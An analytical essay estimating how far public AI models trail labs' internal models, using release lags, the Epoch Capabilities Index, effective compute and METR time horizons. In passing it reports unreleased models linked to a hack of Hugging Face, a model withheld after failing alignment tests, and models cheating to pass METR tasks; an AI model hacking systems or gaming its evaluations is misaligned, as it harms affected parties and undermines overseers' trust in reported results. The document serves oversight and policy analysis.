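# Estimating how far public AI models trail the labs' internal models from release lag and growth rates

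## The calculation and what goes into it

AI companies use and test new models in-house for weeks or months before releasing them. Without access to these internal models, outsiders cannot measure how much better they are than the public ones on a given day. But outsiders can estimate the gap roughly from public records, by multiplying the time earlier models stayed in-house before release by the rate at which released models have been improving.

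There is little doubt that some gap exists. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, described a model that OpenAI had already built but would not release for months, which was good enough to win a gold medal in the most prestigious mathematics competition. By November 2026, Mills (2026) had reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, citing more than two dozen sources, that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they had put on sale. According to the report, one of these, a research version of Anthropic's Claude, had just produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. The sources were anonymous, and "far more powerful" does not specify the size of the gap, which the calculation is meant to estimate.

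### Two frontiers and the gap between them

The *public frontier* is the most capable model that the public can use on a given date. The *internal frontier* is the most capable model that any developer is using or testing in-house on that date. Both terms cover the whole industry, so the two models may well come from different companies. The *hidden gap* is the difference in capability between the two frontiers on the same date. A released model that its developer also uses in-house counts towards both frontiers, so the hidden gap can be zero but not negative.

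The calculation also uses the *release lag*, which is the time from a model's first internal use to its general release, and the *trend rate*, which is the average speed at which the frontier rises on a chosen scale, per month or per year.

The literature does not agree on whether an internally deployed model must be unreleased. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, reject that definition. They count a model as internally deployed if the lab uses it for "privileged tasks", meaning work that shapes the lab's own research or infrastructure, such as writing training code, generating training data or evaluating other models. A model sold to the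 public therefore qualifies if the company's engineers are using it to build its successor. Charnock and colleagues argue that most of the safety questions, such as how much autonomy the model has and who checks its work, are the same whether or not outsiders can also buy access. They use "unreleased" for models that only the developer, or almost only the developer, can use.

*Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes the head of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, who said the company's Astra model was probably its biggest competitive advantage while it was not generally available. OpenAI was already using Astra internally during that period, and the general release gave its staff no reason to stop.

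An unreleased model may or may not be widely used inside the lab. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that Anthropic's staff used an unreleased model, Model 2, "heavily" for coding and other work. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* mentions another, Model 1, which Anthropic did not expect to deploy widely inside or outside the company. The hidden gap depends only on release status and capability, so a model that only a handful of people are testing can set the internal frontier. Heavy internal use of a public model doesn't add to the gap, however much it speeds up the lab's research.

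### The formula

Suppose that the internal frontier rises in a straight line, and that the labs release every advance a fixed time after they first use it. If that time is three months, the public frontier today stands where the internal frontier stood three months ago. The hidden gap is whatever the internal frontier has gained since:

hidden gap = trend rate × release lag

The rate and the lag must use the same unit of time, so a yearly rate needs a lag in years.

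The most convenient scale for a worked example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI fits to models' scores on many benchmarks. Its units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them.

In data from September 2026, Epoch AI found that the ECI frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (trained to work through a problem at length before answering) came out. With a release lag of three months, public models trail the labs' internal models by 14 × 3/12, or 3.5 points.

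A gap of 3.5 points would put public models about as far behind the labs' internal models as GPT-5.2 Pro is behind GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro, which scores 155.07, on 11 December 2025, and GPT-5.4 Pro, which scores 158.55, twelve weeks later. The difference is real but not huge, and it is near the limit of what the index can distinguish, because Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the two scores overlap slightly.

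ECI points can also express gaps between public models. *Frontier Lag* (2026) audited how far the models tested in academic papers trailed the public frontier at the time of testing. For the median paper, the gap was more than 10 points, roughly three times the hidden gap in the example. Readers who learn about AI from journal articles may therefore trail the public frontier by much more than it trails the labs' internal models.

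Some quantities grow by multiplication and not by addition. Training compute is one, and so is the length of the tasks that models can finish. For these the hidden gap is a ratio:

ratio = (yearly growth factor)^(lag in months / 12)

If a quantity quadruples every year, a three-month lag puts the internal frontier ahead by a factor of 4^(3/12), or about 1.41, and a six-month lag puts it ahead by a factor of 2. Because growth compounds, most of the year's increase comes late in the year, so using a quarter of the yearly increase for a three-month lag gives a factor of 1.75, which is too high.

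When a source gives a doubling time, the ratio is 2^(lag / doubling time). Delaney and Acharya (2025) cited METR, an organisation that tests AI models, as finding that the length of software tasks models can complete doubles roughly every seven months. At that pace, a three-month lag gives 2^(3/7), or about 1.35, so the internal models could handle tasks about a third longer than the public ones could. Later measurements call for a different doubling time, but the arithmetic stays the same. Both formulas express one rule, because the logarithm of a quantity that multiplies at a steady rate rises in a straight line.

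### What the formula takes for granted

The multiplication is the easy part. Its answer is right only under five assumptions, and each of them can fail separately.

1. Outsiders know the release lag. In fact they know it only for models that have already come out, and it has varied a lot. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* puts about seven months between the end of GPT-4's main training phase and its release, and ten months of secrecy before o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. At today's rate a ten-month lag would mean a gap of 11.7 points and not 3.5. Redwood's view is that companies now release models fairly quickly once training and evaluations are over. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the delay to grow, because misuse filters, product design, cloud partners and legal review all take effort that a lab in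 a hurry would sooner spend on the next model. And a model like Model 2, which Anthropic never means to release, has no release lag to put into the formula.

2. Outsiders know the trend rate. The answer depends on which stretch of history they fit. Epoch AI's figure for non-reasoning models is 6 points a year, and at that speed three months are worth 1.5 points. An average over two years will also lag behind any recent acceleration. Patel makes the point in words: as progress speeds up, the same calendar delay stands for a larger difference in capability.

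3. Progress inside the labs follows the public trend. Outsiders see only released models, so the rate they measure is the rate of the public frontier. The two rates agree as long as the lag stays constant. If it stretches from three months to six over the course of a year, the public receives only nine months' worth of internal progress in those twelve months, and a public rate of 14 points a year would go with an internal rate of nearly 19.

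4. Equal steps on the scale are equal steps in capability. Epoch AI says that a 10-point jump should "in theory" be as impressive from 140 to 150 as from 100 to 110, and warns that other things people care about need not rise in proportion to the index. The essay *General capability* is more sceptical. It compares the index to IQ, where the spacing of the scores comes from modelling assumptions, so that the step from 115 to 130 is not really the same increment as the step from 85 to 100.

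5. The hidden model lies on the trend line. Individual models scatter around it. Epoch AI's line, extended to 3 December 2026, stands at 168.8, but the 90% band for the next record-setting model runs from 165.2 to 175.0. That scatter is larger than the gap in the worked example. Anthropic's own models illustrate it: according to the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, the company judged Model 2 "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", with nothing like the jump it had seen earlier between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. An outsider with a perfect trend line would have missed both the large step and the small one.

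A wrong lag or a wrong rate scales the answer up or down in proportion, and someone with better data can correct it. *Frontier Lag* shows how large the effect can be. Many of the papers it audited gave no test dates, so the audit had to assume a delay between testing and publication. The median shortfall was 14.8 points with no delay and 3.8 with a delay of a year. Scatter around the line is harder to deal with. It averages out over many models, but a single model sets the internal frontier on any one day, and public data can't show whether that model is above the line. The formula is therefore better at estimating the typical size of the hidden gap than its size in a particular week.

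### Why the answer matters for early warning

Suppose a government wants to act when any AI model gains a dangerous capability, but it tests only models the public can use. A lab's internal model gains the capability first, and public models gain it one release lag later. The government therefore finds out late by at least the release lag, plus the time it takes to run the tests. If the lab never releases the model, the government may not find out until another company's public model catches up.

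By the time a capability appears in a public model, it has been in use inside the lab for months. Liberty quotes the head of Codex as saying that Astra had raised productivity at OpenAI so much that the company moved some plans forward by six months. Harm can also occur before release. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. People tracking only public models would have had no warning of what those systems could do.

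Someone monitoring public models can use an estimate of the hidden gap to lower the alarm threshold. If the danger point is 170 on the ECI scale and the gap is typically 3.5 points, the alarm should go off when a public model reaches 166.5. This correction works in the average case but fails when a lab makes an unusually large advance in private, which is the case that matters most.

The problem could get worse if labs keep models that can carry out AI research internal. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked researchers what the labs would do with such models. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected the companies to keep them internal, and a fifth expected public deployment. One participant called internal-only deployment a big risk factor "because there's just less information".

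The delay can also be useful as what Delaney and Acharya call an "adaptation buffer", in which, for example, security firms with early access to a model find and fix software flaws before attackers can use the public version. That requires someone outside the lab to hear about the capability when it first appears. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it does not specify what developers must disclose about the models themselves. The four disclosures these researchers would prioritize include a broad account of how far internal models' capabilities diverge from those of public ones.

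## Release lag: which dates to count and how long labs have taken

Developers announce the day they release a model, but they seldom say when they started using it. The International AI Safety Report, quoted by Stix and colleagues, states that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments". Anyone who calculates a release lag therefore has to choose two dates from several candidates, and figures that seem to contradict each other often cover different periods for the same model.

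### The candidate dates

A lab builds a large language model over weeks or months and saves copies of it along the way, called checkpoints or snapshots. At least four moments could count as the start of the lag:

1. The end of pretraining, the long opening phase in which the model learns from a vast body of text. By then it has most of its knowledge, but it is not yet much use as an assistant.
2. The first usable checkpoint, meaning the first copy that follows instructions well enough to help with real work. Labs do not announce this moment, and two engineers might well disagree about when it came.
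3. First internal use, when staff beyond the training team get access.
4. The final version, which is the finished copy that the lab will put on sale. Most published test results describe this copy.

Internal use often begins before the final version exists. Anthropic says it gave staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during late-stage training, "with increasingly broad uptake as time went on" (quoted in Pistillo, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, 2026). But a safety check may delay internal use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it.

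The end of the lag could be the announcement, the day selected customers get access, or the general release. For most of the industry's history these fell on or near the same day, but for some of the strongest recent models they have been further apart. OpenAI announced its mathematics-olympiad result in July 2025, when the model's release was still months away. It launched Astra on 3 September 2026 for a limited set of organisations, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users and software developers would get it "in the coming days". Even a general release can be gradual. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* reported that OpenAI's chief executive apologised to subscribers who were still waiting for access.

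First internal use and general release remain the best pair of dates, because a model can advance the internal frontier from the first and the public frontier from the second. The other dates are useful mainly as substitutes when one of these is missing, as is usually the case.

### How much the choice matters for one model

Claude Mythos Preview has the best-documented start of internal use of any recent model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early signs of very strong capabilities led the company to hold a 24-hour internal alignment review, its first, before letting staff use the model widely. Staff got the first early version on 24 February 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic announced the model and opened it to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. The company said it would not make the model generally available.

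Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public on 9 June. That was less than three months after the restricted launch, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Three days later Anthropic suspended access to comply with US export controls, and it restored access on 1 July, according to a company notice that Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog. The lag depends on which of these dates an analyst picks, as follows.

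| Dates counted | Days | Months | Gap at 14 ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First internal use to announcement and partner access | 42 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Announcement to release of Fable 5 | 63 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| First internal use to release of Fable 5 | 105 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| First internal use to return of Fable 5 | 127 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| First internal use to general release of Mythos Preview itself | no end date | – | – |

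The longest of these lags is three times the shortest, so even a careful estimate of the trend rate would not make up for choosing the wrong lag.

The rows that end with Fable 5 depart slightly from the definition of release lag, because Fable 5 is a new model rather than a delayed copy of Mythos Preview. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes it as an update to Mythos Preview. Counting to Fable 5's release measures how long the public waited for something about as good, which is arguably more useful because the hidden gap concerns capability. The 105-day figure is too short for cybersecurity, however. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes filters that detect cybersecurity requests and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 performs only about as well as Opus 4.8 on those tasks.

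The start date is also imperfect. Anthropic gave staff an early version on 24 February and kept training it, so the capabilities the company reported in April had existed internally for less than 42 days.

### Documented lags

GPT-4 is still the clearest complete case, although it is an old one. Pistillo cites OpenAI's system card as saying that the model was available internally for six months before its release in March 2023. Redwood Research's figure of about seven months, mentioned earlier, is measured from the end of the main training phase. The two figures agree well, and the extra month is plausibly the time OpenAI took to make the trained model usable by its staff.

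In a January 2025 essay about the Chinese developer DeepSeek, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been trained 9 to 12 months earlier. That range is longer than the release lag because Amodei was counting back from January 2025, and Anthropic had released the model in June 2024. Training between late January and late April 2024 would put the lag at two to five months, or six to nine months if Amodei meant the upgraded version released in October 2024.

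For most later models, the public evidence gives at best a minimum lag. OpenAI's olympiad model has no published date of first use and no clear end date, because a research model like this reaches customers, if at all, inside a later product with another name. Pistillo quotes Anthropic as having used versions of Claude Opus 4.7 "substantially internally" before release, and notes that OpenAI mentions internal use of a "pre-final version" of GPT-5.5. Neither statement includes a date. For Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, the dates on which outside testers had access give a minimum lag. miclchen collected these dates from public documents in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using an AI model for the research and spot-checking the results.

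A first-use date for Opus 4.7 would not help much. Anthropic already had the stronger Mythos Preview in-house when it released Opus 4.7, so that model's lag is weak evidence of how far the public trailed the best internal model. The average should include only models that advanced the internal frontier. Including second-best models will make the lag look too short if labs release them faster than their best ones, which seems likely when danger is the main cause of delay.

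GPT-6 Astra's release lag was at least 27 days. Forkast reported that OpenAI made an internal determination about the model's capabilities on 7 August 2026, 27 days before the limited launch. A week later, in its article on Anthropic's Model 2, Axios also wrote that OpenAI was slowing Astra's release because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, so the August date does not depend on Forkast alone. At least part of the delay was due to safety work. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the launch, that a model at this level requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. The full lag could be longer, because OpenAI may already have been using the model for some time by 7 August.

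Anthropic had the finished Claude Fable 5.1 in-house for at most three months before releasing it on 1 September 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) puts its knowledge cutoff, the point at which its training data ends, in June of that year, so the company can't have finished it before then. This limit is slightly uncertain, because staff could have used an earlier snapshot with older data.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report suggests the lag may be shorter. It covers events up to 15 July, and Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, counts only two unreleased models in it, neither of which Anthropic expected to release widely. Anthropic describes its risk reports as covering all of its models. If this one did, Fable 5.1 was not yet in use in mid-July and its lag was under seven weeks. This inference deserves little weight because it relies on the report not mentioning Fable 5.1,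 and Anthropic redacted parts of the published version.

No start date for internal use is available for Fable 5 or Fable 5.2. Anthropic refers to "extensive internal use" of Fable 5 before its release but does not say when that began. The product page for Fable 5.2, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists announcements but has nothing about use before the model's release on 9 November 2026. The time between releases can't supply the missing dates, because a lab may be training its next model, and using snapshots of it, before it announces the current one.

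| Model | Start date used | End date used | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of main training phase, 2022 | General release, March 2023 | About 7 months | Redwood Research |
| GPT-4 | Available internally, 2022 | General release, March 2023 | 6 months | Pistillo |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Training, early 2024 | General release, June 2024 | 2 to 5 months | Amodei's remark |
| o1 | Start of the period of secrecy | Release, September 2024 | 10 months | Redwood Research |
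| OpenAI's olympiad model | Announcement, July 2025 | None | "Months", as a forecast | Delaney and Acharya |
| GPT-5 | First outside test access, 10 July 2025 | General release, 7 August 2025 | At least 28 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | First outside test access, 24 January 2026 | General release, 5 February 2026 | At least 12 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Internal use, undated | General release, 2026 | Unknown | Pistillo |
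| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal use, 24 February 2026 | Partner access, 7 April 2026 | 42 days, then no general release | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 | Outside tests, from 2 April 2026 | General release, later in April 2026 | At least 7 days | miclchen |
| Claude Fable 5 | Internal use, undated | General release, 9 June 2026 | Unknown | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | Internal determination, 7 August 2026 | Limited launch, 3 September 2026 | At least 27 days | Forkast, OpenAI |
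| Claude Fable 5.1 | Knowledge cutoff, June 2026 | General release, 1 September 2026 | At most 3 months | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | None published | General release, 9 November 2026 | Unknown | Anthropic |

Averaging the fourth column would be a mistake because it mixes minimums, a maximum, a forecast and a few measurements, and the measurements start from different points in a model's development.

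### Outside testing as a lower bound

Labs often give outside organisations such as METR, Apollo Research or the UK's AI Security Institute early access to a model so they can look for dangerous capabilities before its release. The lab must already have a usable version to share, so the time from the testers' first access to the general release is the minimum time the lab had such a version before the public did.

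The length of a test gives a weaker minimum for the lag than the time from first access to release, because testers usually finish before launch. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 took three weeks, but METR received its first checkpoint four weeks before release. The UK institute tested Claude Opus 4.5 for eight days from 13 November 2025, and Anthropic released the model on 24 November, so the minimum lag is 11 days rather than eight.

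These minimums are short for most of the models in miclchen's list. The UK institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch, and the institute had three working days with Opus 4.6. Apollo Research declined to formally assess Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long. Outside testing of GPT-4o began about two and a half months before its May 2024 launch, though miclchen inferred this from the overall testing period.

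The date a lab gave outside testers access to a model sets only a minimum for the release lag, because the lab may have been using the model long before then. METR received o1-preview on 3 September 2024, nine days before its launch, but by Redwood Research's count, OpenAI had kept o1 secret for ten months, more than thirty times as long. With GPT-4, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before launch, which is close to the whole lag. Because the gap varies this much, multiplying testing windows by a standard factor won't give the true lag.

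The sample includes only models for which someone disclosed a duration, and miclchen warns that these may not represent the industry. The checkpoints that testers saw could also differ meaningfully from the released models.

Regulation could tighten the bound. The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. A developer that followed this would have a release lag of at least four weeks, plus any time it spent with the model before the evaluation. The GPT-5 case just reaches four weeks if one counts the time METR had access to the model rather than the time it spent testing. The documented windows for Anthropic's models in 2025 and 2026 are well under four weeks.

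### The models that never come out

The average of observed lags leaves out models that a lab is still holding back, which is a more basic problem than vague dates. These models tend to have long lags, so the average is too low.

Several such models are publicly known. Anthropic never made Mythos Preview generally available. It had Model 2 in-house by 15 July 2026 and planned not to release it. If Anthropic has kept to that plan, Model 2 had been internal for at least 4.7 months on 5 December. OpenAI expected to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but abandoned that plan after internal tests found safety and alignment problems, according to Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, expected a delay. On the day of those reports, an outsider could not have known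 whether the model would be released late or never.

Medical statisticians face the same difficulty when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. Nobody knows how long those patients will live, but leaving them out would make the disease look deadlier than it is. Survival analysis treats these unfinished cases, called *censored* cases, as partial information. If a lab has held an unreleased model for four months, the model's lag is more than four months, and the calculation should use that fact without guessing the rest.

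In a hypothetical example with six models, the labs released four after 1, 2, 3 and 5 months and are still holding the other two, which have been in-house for 4 and 6 months. An analyst who looks only at the released models gets an average lag of 2.75 months.

The standard alternative is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. At each moment when a release happens, it takes the share of models that stayed in-house among those that could still have come out, and it multiplies these shares together:

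share unreleased after t months = product of (1 − releases / models still in-house), over all release times up to t

| Months since first use | Models still in-house just before | Releases | Share unreleased afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 = 83% |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 83% × 4/5 = 67% |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 67% × 3/4 = 50% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 50% × 1/2 = 25% |

The model that a lab has held for 4 months counts in the first three rows because it was still unreleased at those ages. It is missing from the last row because nobody yet knows what will happen to it at 5 months.

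The average lag is the area under this curve. Up to the six-month mark, that area is 1 + 0.83 + 0.67 + (2 × 0.50) + 0.25, or 3.75 months. This is one month more than the average for the released models alone, a difference of about 1.2 ECI points at 14 points a year. The 3.75 figure is a minimum because it treats the model still in-house at six months as if the lab had released it that day. Treating both unreleased models as if they came out today gives 3.5 months, which is closer than ignoring them but still too low.

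The estimator assumes that a model still in-house has the same chance of release as released models had at the same age. This is doubtful for AI models, because labs hold some back deliberately, sometimes because they are dangerous. In its statement to Axios, Anthropic described Model 2 as one of "many different exploratory versions" that it trains and evaluates with no intention of releasing. If some share of models will never be released, the average lag has no finite value. The median is still finite as long as labs eventually release more than half of their models, so it is the safer number to report.

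An analyst can partly avoid this problem by counting until the public can use any model that is at least as capable, rather than until the model's own release. Mythos Preview's lag then becomes about 105 days instead of endless, leaving aside the restricted fields. Model 2 would stop counting as held back once some public model matched it, whatever Anthropic did with Model 2 itself. However, someone has to judge when a public model has caught up with one that outsiders can't test.

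No method can correct for models that outsiders have never heard of. Survival analysis requires knowing at least that a model exists and when its lag began, and outsiders don't know this for most of Anthropic's many exploratory versions. Most of those versions probably never advanced the internal frontier, but the few that did would make the true lag longer than any estimate from public records.

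### Are lags growing or shrinking?

The data can't show either, because GPT-4 is the only model in the table of documented lags with both a documented period of internal use and a general release. Mythos Preview has a first day of use but no general release. There are no complete observations for the frontier models of 2025 and 2026.

The partial evidence slightly favors the view that lags have shortened for released models. GPT-4 took six months, while Fable 5.1 took at most about three, and the public waited 3.5 months for a model that matched Mythos Preview. But o1 came after GPT-4 and took ten months, so the decline hasn't been steady. Shorter testing windows don't settle whether lags have shortened, since a lab can bring in testers longer after building a model.

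Recent data also understate the lag. A model that entered internal use on 1 October 2026 can appear in a list of lags compiled on 5 December only if its lag was 65 days or less. Models from the same month that take longer to release are still missing. Lags plotted by date of first internal use will therefore appear to fall towards the present even if labs are releasing models no faster.

However, the known cases of labs holding models back cluster in 2026, and Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models late that year. This fits Patel's expectation of longer delays. It can also fit Redwood Research's view that releases follow quickly after evaluations, because the delayed models may be ones that did badly in them. But labs have also begun to disclose more. In its risk reports, Anthropic names internal models that outsiders might never have learned about a few years ago, so some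 of the increase in known cases may come from more reporting.

For frontier models that reached the public in 2026, one to four months is a reasonable working range for release lag. Astra's lag of at least 27 days is at the bottom of that range, and the 105 days from Mythos Preview to Fable 5 are near the top. Only the 105-day figure is based on a dated first use, and it measures the time between two different models.

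## Growth rates on three scales and what a month is worth on each

The other factor in the calculation, the trend rate, depends on the scale. Effective compute measures what a lab puts into a model, the ECI measures how well the model does across many benchmarks, and the time horizon measures how long a task it can finish. Lags of one, three and six months cover most realistic cases. One and three months fall inside the working range for recent frontier models, and six months is the documented lag for GPT-4.

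### Effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a lab spends on training a model. Better algorithms let a lab reach the same performance with fewer operations, so raw operation counts understate progress. Effective compute corrects for this:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year

Suppose a lab trains a new model with ten times as many operations as a base-year model, using methods that need a third as many operations for the same result. The new model's effective compute is then 30 times the base-year model's.

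Growth rates multiply in the same way. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of frontier models was growing by a factor of four to five a year. It also estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance was halving about every eight months, which makes algorithms 2^(12/8), or 2.8, times as efficient each year. If training compute grows by a factor of 4.5 a year, the combined growth is a factor of about 12.7 a year.

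A one-month lag then puts the internal frontier ahead by a factor of 12.7^(1/12), or 1.24. Three months give a factor of 1.9 and six months give 3.6. Over three months, extra training compute alone would give a factor of 1.46, and better algorithms alone would give 1.30.

Most of the uncertainty is in the rate of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's 95% interval for the halving time ran from 5 to 14 months. At 14 months, algorithms become 1.8 times as efficient each year, and effective compute grows by a factor of 8.1. At 5 months, the factors are 5.3 and 24. The fast yearly growth factor for effective compute is three times the slow one, but the gap is much smaller over a three-month lag. Three months is a quarter of a year, so the calculation takes the fourth root of the yearly factor, and effective compute grows by a factor of 1.7 at the slow end and 2.2 at the fast end. If the yearly growth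 factor for training compute also varies between four and five, the range widens only to between 1.6 and 2.3.

The age of these inputs is a bigger worry than the width of the interval. The algorithmic estimate used language models from 2012 to 2023 and measured how much compute they needed to learn to predict text. Reasoning models came later, and much of their advantage comes from additional training after they learn to predict text and from longer reasoning during use. The estimate misses both, so the true rate could well be higher. Outsiders also can't easily check the result against a particular model, because the leading labs seldom publish how much compute they used.

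Effective compute is an input, so a model with 1.9 times as much of it is not 1.9 times as capable. Effective compute grows by a factor of 12.7 a year and the ECI rises 14 points a year, so each doubling of effective compute corresponds to roughly 3.8 ECI points. This conversion combines estimates from different periods, so it is only a rough guide.

### Testing intervals in early safety policies

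Labs once used effective compute to decide when a model needed new safety tests. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to checking for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training. It also required a check every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. The tests had a safety buffer of about sixfold in effective compute, so that a model would trigger a warning well before it became dangerous. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in beta in December 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or after a major algorithmic breakthrough.

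These intervals help gauge the size of the hidden gap. If effective compute grows by a factor of 12.7 a year, it doubles in about 3.3 months and quadruples in about 6.5. A three-month gap is therefore nearly as much progress as OpenAI considered enough in 2023 to call for new tests, and a six-month gap nearly reaches Anthropic's fourfold step. At this pace, Anthropic's calendar rule would usually have applied before its compute rule.

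Both companies later changed their approach. In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold step but lengthened the interval to six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. It has since moved to periodic risk reports. OpenAI dropped the doubling rule in April 2025. Its revised framework covers new frontier models it plans to release and internal-only agents that represent a "substantial increase" in capability, a term OpenAI does not quantify.

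Anthropic's July 2026 policy also has a threshold for the speed of progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets it when capabilities advance, or when it expects them to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating the research, not from more compute or other inputs. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Anthropic is already about twice the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

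If effective compute grew twice as fast, a three-month lag would amount to a factor of 3.6 instead of 1.9.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single benchmark can follow AI progress for long. Early models score near zero on a hard one, and later models get almost everything right on an easy one. Epoch AI joins many benchmarks into one scale with a statistical model that treats each benchmark a little like an exam question:

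expected score = σ(a × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%.

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best reproduce the actual scores. Two AI models that never took the same test can still get comparable numbers if other models link their tests. Because the equation uses only the difference between C and D, adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would not change the predicted scores. Epoch AI therefore has to set a zero point and a unit, and does so by fixing the capability values of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

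On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model at 150 would score 50%, and a model 3.5 points higher, equivalent to a three-month lead, would score 59%. On an easier benchmark with a difficulty of 120 and the same slope, those two models would score 95% and 97%. The same three-month gap is therefore much harder to see on a benchmark the models have almost mastered than on one that suits their level.

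The current index draws on 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models, according to Epoch AI. Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales the scores so that random guessing counts as zero. On a test with four choices per question, a raw score of 62.5% becomes 50%. Epoch AI also corrects for faulty questions. An early version of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, had errors in 43% of the problems in its three lower tiers, so Epoch AI raised those scores to compensate. If a model has results at several settings, Epoch AI uses the best one. It excludes models with fewer than four benchmark scores from the fit, which rules out nearly every model a lab hasn't released.

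METR's time horizon is one of the 59 benchmarks in the ECI, so the two measures are not fully independent, but the overlap is small because the ECI includes 58 others.

The frontier advances 14 points a year, or 1.17 points a month, so a one-month lag is worth 1.2 points, a three-month lag 3.5, and a six-month lag 7.

Other calculations from the same index give similar rates. GPT-5.4 Pro beat GPT-5.2 Pro by 3.5 points after twelve weeks, or 15 points a year. The index's two reference models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, are 20 points apart and were released a little under 14 months apart, which makes nearly 18 points a year. Reasoning models arrived between those two releases and brought a one-off jump as well as a steeper slope, according to Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). Averaging across the jump gives a higher rate than the steady climb on either side of it, so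 14 points a year is the better guide for a lag with no such jump. At the rate of nearly 18 points a year, three months would be worth 4.4 points.

### How METR measures time horizon

Unlike ECI points, METR's scale has an everyday meaning, because it expresses a model's ability as the length of a task in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the four steps of the procedure.

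1. METR times people on each task. It hires skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times.
2. METR gives each AI model the same tasks, with software that lets it use tools. It launches six runs per task, and a program scores the results. Reviewers then look for runs in which the model got a passing score by cheating.
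3. For each AI model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time for the task. The time horizon is the point where this curve crosses 50%.
4. METR plots the horizons of frontier models against their release dates, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same space, and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve in the third step as:

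log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. α is higher for more capable models, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so log₂(t) = α/β and the horizon is 2^(α/β). If t is in minutes and a model has α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, its horizon is 2^7, or 128 minutes. This model would succeed on 35% of tasks twice as long and 65% of tasks half as long. Raising α by β doubles the horizon.

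Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR does not use release dates to estimate the horizons. METR therefore observed the exponential growth rather than assuming it. They object to treating equal multiples of the horizon as equally hard steps, but this concerns the spacing of the scale more than the speed of the trend.

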